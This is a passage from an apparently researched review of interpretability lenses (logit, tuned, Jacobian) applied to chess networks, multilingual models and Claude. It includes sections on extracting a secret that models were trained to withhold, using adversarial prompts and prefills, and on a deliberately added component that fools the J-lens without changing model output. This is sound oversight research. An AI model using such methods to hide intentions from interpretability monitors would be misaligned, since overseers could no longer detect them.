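They then intervened on this shift. For each feature and layer, they computed the direction in the stream that most increases the full network's preference for the feature, averaged over 10,000 positions. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction at all 64 squares steers the network. The best setting, chosen on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, was at layer 13 and weakened the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. With this setting, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the separate set.

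Random directions, tuned in the same way, did less well, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. But the answers to these puzzles are nearly always aggressive moves, so steering towards aggression should help even if no earlier layer had found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues checked how well each of 31 features distinguishes captures, checks and similar moves from others. Steering with features that distinguished them better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles (rank correlation 0.45). Three of the four safety features still did better than this relationship predicted, so move type explains part of the 71.7% but probably not all of it.

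Steering at layer 2 provides more specific evidence of an override. It hardly changed the right move's probability in the intermediate readouts, and about three quarters of the move's gain in log odds came in the final layer. Steering seems to have made the final layer suppress the right move less, rather than producing a better solution in earlier layers.

Training did not encourage this caution on the forgotten puzzles. Like Leela Zero's policy head, the network learns from search results, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the same search on each puzzle, using the settings that generated its training data. The search ranked the correct move first in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles and gave it an average probability of 93.1%.

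The last layer may still be worth having because its corrections help more often than they hurt. Among 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves, the layer 13 readout gets about 5,500 wrong, and the last layer corrects them. In the forgotten set, the last layer overrides 3,781 correct moves. The comparison is rough because the two sets have slightly different selection rules, but it shows how training could preserve a bias toward cautious moves that is wrong on thousands of identifiable positions. In play, search also corrects most of these errors. When limited to examining 800 positions, the engine chose the right first move in 97.8% of the forgotten puzzles.

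## Translation and few-shot tasks: what vocabulary readouts misname or miss

In a chess network, each logit belongs to one move, so it is always clear which move a readout ranks highest, even if the move is bad. A multilingual language model has several tokens for the same idea, so a readout can identify the right idea but still be misleading about how the model represents it. A readout can also miss content that has no corresponding word, such as the position signal that helps GPT-2 small choose between two names.

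### English words on the way to Chinese

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. English made up 89.7% of the models' training text and Chinese 0.13%. The versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters have 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively.

In the main task, the prompt listed four words in a language such as French, each with its Chinese translation. It then gave a fifth word, such as "fleur", and stopped where the Chinese translation should begin. In another task the model had to repeat a Chinese word, and in a third it had to fill in the missing word in a Chinese sentence, such as the translation of "A ___ is used to play sports like soccer and basketball". Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that are single tokens and whose English translations are also single tokens, so one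 readout gives the probabilities of both 花 and "flower".

When the 70-billion-parameter model translated into Chinese, the readouts went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

In the first half of the layers, the entropy of the readouts is close to 15 bits, the value for equal probabilities across all 32,000 tokens. Then "flower" becomes likely, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains any English. 花 overtakes it only near the end. The pattern was similar in the smaller models, for answers in German, French and Russian, and in Mistral-7B, a model from another company.

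The exception was repeating Chinese words, where Chinese rose together with English or even faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own single-token words. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Their results for Estonian count against this, because Estonian also overtook English at intermediate layers when the smallest model repeated a word, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

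"Do Llamas Work in English?" avoids the tuned lens because it would tend to convert an English readout at layer 50 into Chinese, hiding the effect under study.

### A pivot language, shared concepts or a scoring bias

The readouts have at least three possible explanations. The model may translate the problem into English, solve it there and translate the answer back, which would make English a pivot language. It may instead represent meanings in a form shared by all its languages but closer to English tokens. Or W_U may give English tokens higher scores for reasons that have little to do with meaning, such as the length of their vectors or how often they occur.

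Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation based on shared concepts. Their main evidence is a quantity they call token energy, which measures how closely a state h lines up with the token directions in W_U:

E(h)² = mean of cos²(h, u_v) / mean of cos²(u_v, u_w).

The first mean is over all tokens v, and the second is over all pairs of tokens v and w. In the 70-billion-parameter model, E stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30% as the readouts switched to Chinese. While the readouts were in English, therefore, most of the state pointed in directions that hardly affect the scores.

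Such a state can still give a confident readout because the vectors are long. After normalization, a state in this model has a length of about 90.5, ignoring the learned scales, and the average token vector has a length of 1.52. The logit is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, or about 138 times the cosine. A cosine of 0.1 means that only 1% of the state's squared length lies along the token's direction, but it gives a logit of 13.8. If every other token had a logit of zero, softmax would turn that into a probability of 97%.

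So a near-certain readout of "flower" could depend on a very small part of the state, which is a good reason not to equate the state with the English word. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the state consists of language-neutral concepts, because a model that used English as a pivot would also have to store the target language and the context somewhere.

The same arithmetic makes it plausible that the scoring favors tokens with longer vectors. The lengths of Llama-2's token vectors have a standard deviation of 0.23. A token whose vector is one standard deviation longer than average gets a logit 2.1 higher than an average token at the same cosine of 0.1, which makes it about eight times as likely. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), a study of models that slip into the wrong language, removes this advantage by ranking tokens by cosine alone. The adjusted ranking was a useful guide to the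 right language, but vector length explained only some of the errors. Those errors occur in a model's output, so they don't show whether the same bias affects Llama-2's middle layers. Ranking the tokens there by cosine would test this directly.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found signs of a more general tendency towards English. On an English-to-Nynorsk task (Nynorsk is a written form of Norwegian), the combined probability of English function words rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. Function words, such as articles and prepositions, carry little of an answer's content, so these readouts look more like a default to English than an English draft of the answer. For Russian and Chinese answers, the correct script stayed unlikely until layer 24.

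In activation patching, each change began at about the same layers, so the default probably reflects something that later layers use. But the tasks started from English, which may have encouraged English readouts.

### English in ordinary sentences

Having a model produce a single word after a rigid prompt is a narrow test. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate readouts. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four models, whereas Gemma's training focused on English.

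Nouns and verbs appeared in English most often. In Llama and Aya, function words rarely did. This need not conflict with the 47% for English function words on the Nynorsk task, because Schut and colleagues looked for a translation of the particular word the model wrote, while *Language Defaults Before Content* added up the probabilities of English function words whether or not they matched the answer.

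Schut and colleagues also tested whether directions derived from English affect the output. They built steering vectors from sentences about a topic, such as animals, and added them to a model's activations while it was writing in another language. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked better than vectors built from sentences in the language the model was writing. This result would be hard to explain if the English readouts came only from a bias in W_U.

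Schut and colleagues conclude that the models make key decisions in an English-centred space. Their steering results are consistent with that conclusion, but also with the models using shared concepts that have an English bias. Most of the models' training text was English, so English examples may give a cleaner estimate of the same shared direction.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that languages share concepts. They mixed the states for one fact in two languages, such as "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation, in different proportions. The language of the answer changed with the mix, while accuracy stayed roughly between the levels for the two languages. This suggests that the fact and the language are at least partly separate components of the state. The mixtures still produced English answers more readily, so the separation doesn't remove the bias towards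 English.

### Models trained on other languages

If the readouts reflect the training text, a model trained heavily on Japanese should show Japanese words in its middle layers. Earlier research reported this for LLM-jp, a family of models trained on Japanese and English. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested a later version, LLM-jp-3, alongside Qwen2.5, trained on a large share of Chinese text, and Gemma3, a mainly English model.

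The study used software to identify the language of the tokens in the readouts, then scored how consistently each language appeared in the second half of each model's layers. It also added distracting text to the prompts, varying the text's language and amount. On Japanese questions about geography and culture, Japanese was the most consistent language for LLM-jp-3 in nine of ten conditions. On Chinese questions, however, English was the most consistent language for Qwen2.5 in eight of ten. The training text evidently matters, but a model's main non-English language doesn't always dominate its middle layers.

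These labels are rough. Qwen2.5 answered at most 1% of the Chinese questions correctly, so its readouts mostly come from failed attempts. Gemma3 also got the label Chinese under this score in six of ten conditions with Japanese questions, possibly because Chinese and Japanese share many characters, which makes a single token hard to classify.

The hypothesis was that models would do better when they kept to one language. On English questions with English distractions, accuracy and consistency were almost perfectly correlated in LLM-jp-3, but Gemma3 showed almost the opposite result. Each correlation comes from only five conditions, and Gemma3's scores barely varied, but together the results give little support for a general rule.

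The choice of readout can also change the apparent language. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) examined the Jacobian lens, which corrects each state by its average first-order effect on the final layer before applying the output matrix. This average is estimated from a sample of text, so the study fitted one lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts. On a Ministral model, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed on only 1–10%.

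On a Qwen model, the text used to fit a lens could change the apparent language of a whole readout. For 39 of 80 prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin with the lens fitted on English text and Chinese with the lens fitted on Chinese text, although both were applied to the same states. This split was less frequent with 300 fitting texts, and it did not occur when the expected answer was a digit or a name that is the same in both languages. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it isn't fitted on any text, but it still depends on whatever biases W_U acquired in training.

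The English readouts are therefore good evidence that a model often represents the right meaning before it represents the right word in the target language. The best explanation seems to be that the model uses concepts shared across languages but biased toward English, though the way W_U scores English tokens may also contribute. The readouts are not enough to show that the model thinks in English.

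### Steering towards answers the lens can't read

The opposite mistake is to conclude that something is missing from a state because the lens doesn't show it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied this with function vectors, which are directions that can make a model perform a task without any examples in the prompt. To build one, Nadaf averaged the model's states over 15 prompts that contained worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples:

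function vector = mean state with examples − mean state without examples.

Nadaf then added a multiple of this vector to the last position of a new prompt with no examples. The study covered 12 tasks, each with eight prompt wordings, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each task, Nadaf reports the best result across layers and steering strengths.

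Averaged over the six models, steering produced the right plural for 96% of words, the right past tense for 91% and the right Spanish translation for 86%. It gave the right capital for 67% of countries and the right first letter for 63% of words, but it correctly reversed only 13% of words. The vectors also transferred to other wordings. In the base version of Llama, a vector for antonyms scored 73.8% on the wording used to build it and 74.4% on the others.

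Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the lens didn't show the answer. Nadaf counted the lens as successful if, at its best layer, the right token was among the top ten for more than 10% of prompts, and steering as successful if its accuracy was above 10%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both succeeded in 58, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one.

In one of the ten cases, the base version of Llama named the right capital 88% of the time when Nadaf used the best wording and added the function vector at layer 4. The capital appeared in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts, at layer 32. Nadaf interprets such cases as evidence that function vectors work through parts of the state that the output matrix can't decode.

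The comparison is not entirely direct, because the lens readings come from runs without steering. In those runs, the model named the right capital only 8% of the time, so there may have been no correct answer for the lens to detect.

Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and the figure for capitals rose only to 7.8%. But layer 32 is Llama's last, where the lens gives the model's own output, so if the model names the right capital 88% of the time, that capital can't be missing there. The mismatch probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens reading counted only if it gave the answer's first token at the very next position. A model that starts with "the city of" would pass the steering test and fail the lens test. Some of this gap, perhaps most of it, may therefore have nothing to do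 with how the state stores the answer.

### Weak corrections and weak probes

Another possible explanation is that the states contained the answer in a different frame from W_U's. Nadaf tested this with a restricted tuned lens:

T(h) = (1 + δ) ⊙ h + b.

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, so the correction can rescale and shift each coordinate but can't mix them. In a slightly larger set of 14 cases where only steering had worked, the correction made only one answer readable.

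Failure with such a limited correction is weaker evidence against a mismatch between frames than failure with a full one would be. Nadaf argues that it is stronger, and takes the result to rule out a mismatch. In the three-word network, a quarter turn moved the first coordinate's content into the second. A diagonal correction can't move it back, so it would fail even if the state contained all the information needed for the answer. Nadaf also trained each correction on only about 8,000 states, compared with the roughly 66 million tokens that Belrose and colleagues used for the full tuned lens.

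A trained classifier with one hidden layer did better. It recovered information about the answer in five of the ten original cases, and Nadaf checked that the same classifier did worse when trained on shuffled answers. In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, for example, the classifier's top ten included the right first letter for 91% of words, compared with 8% for the logit lens. This is good evidence that the lens can miss information in a state.

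The five cases where the classifier failed are much less informative. For past tenses in the base version of Mistral, the logit lens found the right token for every word, while the classifier didn't find any. The classifier learned its output words from fewer than 100 examples and was tested on new ones, so it can fail even when the answer is easy to read.

### Instructions without words

The function vectors are a clearer example of content that the lens can't decode. Nadaf passed them through the output layer and looked at the top 50 tokens. For the past-tense task, these included fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, only 0.3–3.5% of the top tokens, depending on the model, were correct answers to any question in the task.

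A single vector serves about 90 different verbs, so it can't favour "went" or "sang" without being wrong for most of the others. It has to act more like an instruction that later layers apply to the particular verb. Someone who judged the vector by its word list would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

An instruction can eventually lead to a readable answer. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the vector for naming an object's colour raised the lens's success rate from about 1% to 92%. The readouts hardly changed for the Llama and Gemma tasks where only steering had worked. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write the answer into directions that W_U can decode, while vectors in the other models mainly redirect attention or feed-forward layers. The scoring problem makes the difference between models hard to interpret.

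States also hold much that the model doesn't need for its answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to three vision-language models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Simple classifiers recovered almost every tested property from the residual stream, including the sphere's material and the colours of other objects. The final scores for "Yes" and "No" mostly contained information that could change the answer, such as how much noise had been added to the image.

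Tracking the same two scores through all the layers with a tuned lens recovered much of the rest. A readout can therefore carry information about a metal surface even though neither of its words refers to metal.

### Recovering a secret word

Sometimes the readout shows a word that the model withholds from its output. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, with a different secret word for each copy. The training conversations contained hints about the word but never the word itself, so each copy had to infer it. The copies also learned not to confirm a correct guess.

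In the copy whose secret was "smile", the lens gave the word a high probability at around layers 30 to 37 of 42, though the model never wrote it. The probability tended to peak at positions where the next word was easy to predict. To automate the search, Cywiński and colleagues averaged the readouts at layer 32 over the whole response and excluded every word the model had written. They compared this with simpler methods, using ten prompts per model:

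| Method | Secrets found at least once in ten tries | Correct tries |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before the game | 15% | 2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top guess | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five | 55% | 35% |
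| Logit lens, top guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five | 75% | 35% |

The lens clearly did better than asking the model, even with adversarial prompts. It did worse than a second model that read the hints, even though the lens had five guesses per prompt to reach its 75% and the second model had only one. Cywiński and colleagues expect the second model to be less useful against a system that hides an objective instead of giving hints about a word. That is reasonable, but a hidden objective would also be harder for the lens, which is best at finding single tokens.

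The recovery rates for the first 20 models may be too high because those models trained only on the game. A follow-up by the researchers, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), reports that an early version of their new word-game models had learned activations biased towards the secret, which made methods that use internal states "unrealistically effective". They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in.

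A small auditor model still guessed the retrained models' secret word more often when it received the lens's top tokens along with an ordinary response containing hints. Tokens from the original Gemma, which had no secret, did not help, so the gain came from what the retrained models had learned and not just from giving the auditor more words.

When a prompt asked directly for the secret, neither the lens nor any other method helped much. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a request without using the secret, so the word may never appear in the states to which the lens is applied. On two other kinds of secret, the user's gender and an encoded instruction, writing the start of the model's answer for it succeeded more than 90% of the time, a much higher rate than that of methods that used internal states.

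That trick worked less well for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed the English token. It worked noticeably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, since training had suppressed the concept less than the token.

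## Claude Sonnet 4.5: correcting the lens for changes between layers

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same basis as the output layer, and it is of little use at layers where this is false. The tuned lens corrects for differences in basis, but it is trained to match the final output, so it can hide intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues proposed a correction that isn't trained to match that output. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average effect that a small change in a layer's state has on the final state. They tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

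### An average of derivatives

A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. Suppose we change the state h_(l,t), at layer l and position t, by a tiny amount. The final state at position t shifts slightly, and so do the final states at later positions, because attention carries information forward. For each position t′ from t onwards, the Jacobian describes this shift to first order. The J-lens averages these matrices over every t, every t′ ≥ t and a sample of texts:

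J_l = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t).

It then multiplies a state by the average and passes the result through the usual output steps:

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l)).

Setting J_l to the identity matrix I gives the logit lens. If later layers didn't respond to the state, only the skip connections would carry a change forward, and J_l would equal I up to a scale that normalization cancels.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a single token's score as the dot product of the state with one fixed direction, divided by a number that is the same for every token. Each token therefore has one J-lens direction per layer, and normalization doesn't affect the ranking of tokens.

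The three-word network shows the correction at work. A quarter turn of its middle state, from (0.7, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.7), changed the logit lens readout from "dog" to "car". Suppose the last layer turns the state back and adds (0.9, −0.1), so that it converts any (x, y) into (y + 0.9, −x − 0.1). The first coordinate of the result rises one for one with y, and the second falls one for one with x, which gives

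| J | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| first coordinate | 0 | 1 |
| second coordinate | −1 | 0 |

Multiplying (−0.8, 0.7) by J gives (0.7, 0.8), and the readout is "dog". This result does not include the vector (0.9, −0.1), which is the same for every state, so its derivative is zero. The tuned lens gave "cat" because its offset included that vector.

Averaging matters when later layers treat a state differently in different texts. If they rotated it 90 degrees clockwise in half the texts and 90 degrees counterclockwise in the other half, the two matrices would cancel and J would be zero. Gurnee and colleagues want this cancellation because they are trying to isolate a direction's general effect, and a Jacobian from a single text mixes that with how the model uses the direction in that text.

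They averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from a mixture resembling the model's training data. Each text requires one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients in training) per coordinate of the final state, so a network with 5,000 coordinates requires 5,000 passes. The result is one matrix per layer, which works on any later prompt. Ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses on Sonnet 4.5. By default, the final state in the formula is the one just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise.

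### Three lenses on six sets of prompts

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in its answer. The sets covered multi-step factual questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and typing errors. A lens counted as recovering a concept if the concept was among its top k tokens at any layer, and the overall score combined results for many values of k.

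The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on factual questions and associations and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the token after the readout position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token reveals little.

The answer to one factual question was "red", with Mars as an unstated intermediate step. The J-lens gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red* as depth increased. The logit lens also gave *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth it produced fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave *red* from 38% depth onwards. At some layers *Mars* appeared further down its list, below words related to the output.

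The scores probably understate what the J-lens adds in earlier layers, because a success at any layer counts and many concepts stay in the stream until late layers, where the logit lens can recover them too. Neel Nanda makes this point in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. On the factual questions, erasing a concept along its J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as erasing it along the direction from either of the other lenses. Removing a token's J-lens direction ought to have a large effect, because it is by construction the direction along which a small change raises the token's score most, on average. In a harder test, they swapped a state's components along two concepts' directions and counted how often the model's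 answer changed to the one that the new concept implied. Swaps along J-lens directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions in all three sizes of Claude they tested.

The order reverses for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence from the output than even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature of the method, which is reasonable given the recovery results, but it means that agreement with the output is a poor test of whether a J-lens is working.

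### Where the lenses agree

The three lenses differed most in the early layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, no two of them agreed on the top token, and none gave meaningful words. Between about 38% and 58% of the depth, the J-lens began to show intermediate concepts, while the logit lens mostly did not. Over the same layers, the average cosine similarity between the two lenses' directions for a token rose from near zero to around 0.7. From about 62% to 92% of the depth, the logit lens began to show useful concepts too, and its readouts moved steadily closer to the J-lens's. The tuned lens's readouts differed from those of the other two until the last few layers, where all three converged on the next token.

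In the first third of the layers, the directions of the logit and tuned lenses had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but their readouts disagreed. The tuned lens's constant offset caused nearly all of the disagreement. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset, the KL divergence between the readouts fell almost to zero. The tuned lens was in effect the logit lens plus a fixed vector here, so its better predictions came from a term that doesn't depend on the input.

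The same may not be true of GPT-Neo, where Belrose and colleagues did not separate the effects of the offset and the change of basis.

### Derivatives and regressions

The J-lens and the tuned lens both replace the later layers with a matrix, yet the J-lens should show intermediate steps that the tuned lens skips. Nanda explains this by comparing derivatives, which the J-lens uses, with regression, which is close to what the tuned lens does. Regression finds the final state that usually follows when a concept is present, including whatever later layers typically compute from that concept. A derivative describes the effect of making the concept very slightly stronger in an arbitrary text, a change too small to trigger that computation.

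For example, let x be the strength of "spider" in a state, and suppose x is 2 in one text out of 100 and 0 in the rest. A later neuron adds ReLU(x − 1) units of "eight" to the stream, which is 1 in the spider text and 0 elsewhere. A regression line has a slope of 0.5, so regression counts each unit of "spider" as half a unit of "eight". The derivative is 1 in the spider text, where the neuron is active, and 0 in the other 99, so its average is 0.01. The skip connection carries "spider" itself forward with a derivative of 1 in every text, so the J-lens shows almost only "spider".

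The example also shows that Nanda goes slightly too far in concluding that the model can't process the concept any further. A neuron that is already active does pass on the small change. "Eight" is missing from the readout because the neuron is inactive in nearly all the texts being averaged. If "spider" appeared in half of them, the average derivative would be 0.5, the same as the regression slope.

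The contrast disappears if states follow a normal distribution, because the average derivative then equals the slope of the best-fitting linear regression. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show this using Stein's lemma in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They treat the J-lens as an approximation to that regression and count any difference between the two as error. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, this error and the error from ignoring curvature both shrank as the starting layer got closer to the output. They attribute the lens's failure in early layers to these errors being larger there.

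Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the states of transformers are far from normally distributed, because a few coordinates are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The objection seems right, and it changes what the "error" means. A concept that is absent from most texts and strong in a few, as in the spider example, is also far from normally distributed, and in that example the gap between derivative and regression kept the answer out of the readout. Some of what Yan and colleagues count against the lens may therefore be the source of its advantage.

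Ostrow and colleagues describe which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they write the length of Jv as a product:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_position(v) × ρ_context(v).

Here a is the average size of the effect on final states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how similar the effect is across later positions and across texts. A document's topic should have a high position factor because it stays relevant for many tokens, whereas a word's part of speech matters only briefly. The equation is true by definition, so the measured values are more informative. In four open models, all three factors fell steadily from the strongest J-lens directions to the weakest, on texts that had not gone into the average. Directions from standard statistical methods showed this ordering much less.

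### Counting later positions

The J-lens also differs from the other lenses by including positions after the one it is applied to. Nanda shows why this helps, using the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier research found that models retrieve facts about a person at the last token of the name, before it is clear which fact will be relevant. The state at "Jordan" therefore contains "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear a few tokens later. A derivative taken only at "Jordan" would miss most of that connection, while one that extends to "of" includes it.

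Gurnee and colleagues tried variants of the J-lens that used only the same position or only later ones, and report fairly consistent results. But Nanda concludes from the same experiments that most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens at recovering concepts came from later positions, because the same-position version did only slightly better than the logit lens in that test.

Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of starting and final positions and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. In many of these pairs, the two positions were identical or neighbouring. Others involved a few tokens that affected many later positions or received information from many earlier ones. Averaging only the top 10–20% of pairs significantly improved the recovery of intermediate concepts, which suggests that the remaining pairs mostly add noise.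 Another variant, R-Lens, replaces the derivatives with coefficients from relevance propagation, a method for tracing an output back through a network. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), it produced fewer irrelevant tokens and showed some concepts at earlier layers.

### Why concepts point towards words

None of this explains why the direction that represents an intermediate concept should be related to W_U. A network could store "basketball" at layer 20 in a direction unrelated to the direction that outputs the word, and translate between them when needed. Nanda finds it surprising that the logit lens works at all, and suggests two reasons why it does.

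The simpler explanation is that a model uses the same stored concept in many ways, and one of the most common is to output the concept's name. If the layers use a consistent direction for the concept, that direction has to raise the word's score in at least some texts.

The other reason is more speculative. Many parts of a network write and use the concept, and they all need the same direction, but almost any direction would work. A given training text involves only a few of those parts and may reinforce a fairly arbitrary direction. If each of these directions leans even slightly towards the word's row in W_U, that component will add up over many texts while the rest cancels out. The parts would then converge on the direction of that row.

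Skip connections and weight decay discourage sudden changes of frame but don't favour any particular frame. A meeting point would explain why the layers use W_U's frame, because it would pull the intermediate layers towards it. Nanda gives no direct evidence for this idea. Measuring how concept directions line up with W_U during training would be a good test.

### Results on open models

Nanda tested the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They used 25 texts and left out the first four tokens of each because their states were unusually large. The multilingual and typing-error results replicated. Scores on associations were poor, but Nanda counts that test as a success because it accepted only one answer and related words ranked much higher than others. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimental mistakes or because the model is weaker than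 Sonnet.

The results on the factual questions were ambiguous. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions may be closely related, so swapping France could work partly by changing Paris directly. In Anthropic's experiments, swapping the intermediate concept worked significantly better than swapping the answer at the relevant layers, which counts against this explanation for Claude.

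In an example from *J-Space* (2026), the J-lens revealed related words at earlier layers than the logit lens did. The model was Gemma-3-4b-pt, which has 34 layers, and the prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, *spiders* appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, *spider* and *legs* appeared only after layer 26.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports a larger test on the instruction-tuned version of that model, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". For the US questions that the model answered correctly, the correct state entered the J-lens's top five at the city's name from a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. A wrong state, used as a control, never entered the J-lens's top five. This rules out a general preference for state names, but a reading at layer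 7 could still reflect a loose association between Dallas and Texas. The causal evidence comes from a later layer, layer 21, where swapping one state for another (such as Texas for California) along J-lens directions produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, compared with 38% for logit lens directions.

The logit lens directions did better at a different task, making the model output a given word immediately. Zahedi and colleagues added the word's direction to the state at the last token of prompts that, for example, paired countries with capitals or words with their opposites. With the logit lens direction, this worked for at least 90% of words from layers 6–8 onwards, but with the J-lens direction only from layers 22–30. For the same word, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

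A middle layer therefore seems to have two directions for the same word. The first passes along the skip connections to the output almost unchanged, and later layers use the second as an input. The first is evidence that the layer shares a basis with W_U, even at layer 7, where the logit lens shows little of interest. This evidence is limited because each added vector was as long as the state. The experiment shows that later layers leave a large addition mostly intact, but the network may not normally store words that way.

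The clearest negative result came from GPT-2, the model for which nostalgebraist developed the logit lens. A J-lens fitted on 30 texts ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers on GPT-2 medium. Refitting on 150 texts changed almost nothing. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the J-lens's average rank for the token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still ranked the token higher at every layer.

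Next-token prediction was also the J-lens's worst task in Sonnet 4.5, so these numbers don't show whether it can find intermediate concepts in GPT-2. But it also did worse at predicting the following five tokens. That result is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens averages over later positions. There may be little to correct in GPT-2, since the logit lens already works unusually well on it.

### Directions that real states never take

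A derivative describes what would happen if a state moved in a given direction, even if no text ever moves it that way. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) treats the states that occur in practice as a curved surface inside a much larger space. At each state, it splits the Jacobian into a part for directions along the surface and a part for directions that leave it. The network's behaviour on real text determines only the first part.

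Suppose the real states in a two-dimensional network are spread evenly over the right half of a circle of radius 1. If a layer adds (length² − 1) to the score of "toaster", it adds nothing for any real state. But making a state slightly longer would raise the score, so the derivative points outwards. Averaged over the half circle, the derivative is a vector of length 1.27 pointing right. A J-lens would then give the state (1, 0) a "toaster" score of 1.27, even though the layer never raises that score on a real input.

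Mackey and colleagues proved a general version of this result and demonstrated it on LLaMA-3.2 3B. They added a small trained component after layer 16 and ran the model on the sentence "time flies like an arrow, fruit flies like a banana". In the J-lens readout, "toaster" rose to first place and "banana" fell to 83rd. The model's most likely continuation stayed the same, and its output distribution barely changed, with a KL divergence of about 0.0006.

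The demonstration shows that a J-lens readout could be wrong even if the model behaves normally on every test, which matters if people use the lens to look for concealed intentions. It doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces misleading readouts, because someone built this component deliberately.

To address this, Mackey and colleagues kept only the part of the Jacobian along the surface in three open models, but this made recovery of intermediate concepts substantially worse. Most of the useful signal was in the part that leaves the surface. In the middle and late layers, the derivatives along the surface varied so much between texts that they largely cancelled when averaged.

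How literally to take this depends on how accurately they located the surface. They estimated it by tracing small changes in the input embeddings through the network, a method they had validated on a network with only 16 dimensions. In a large model, the estimate could miss some directions in which real states vary, and movement in those directions would be wrongly counted as leaving the surface.

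### Missing names and false positives

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can only show concepts as single tokens. "Prompt injection" shows up as *prompt* and *injection*, and "blackmail" as the fragment *black*. To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built directions for about 12,700 common words from the model's average state just before each word appeared. In the blackmail example, this version showed the whole word. But this version depends on which states tend to precede a word, so it shares some of the tuned lens's problems.

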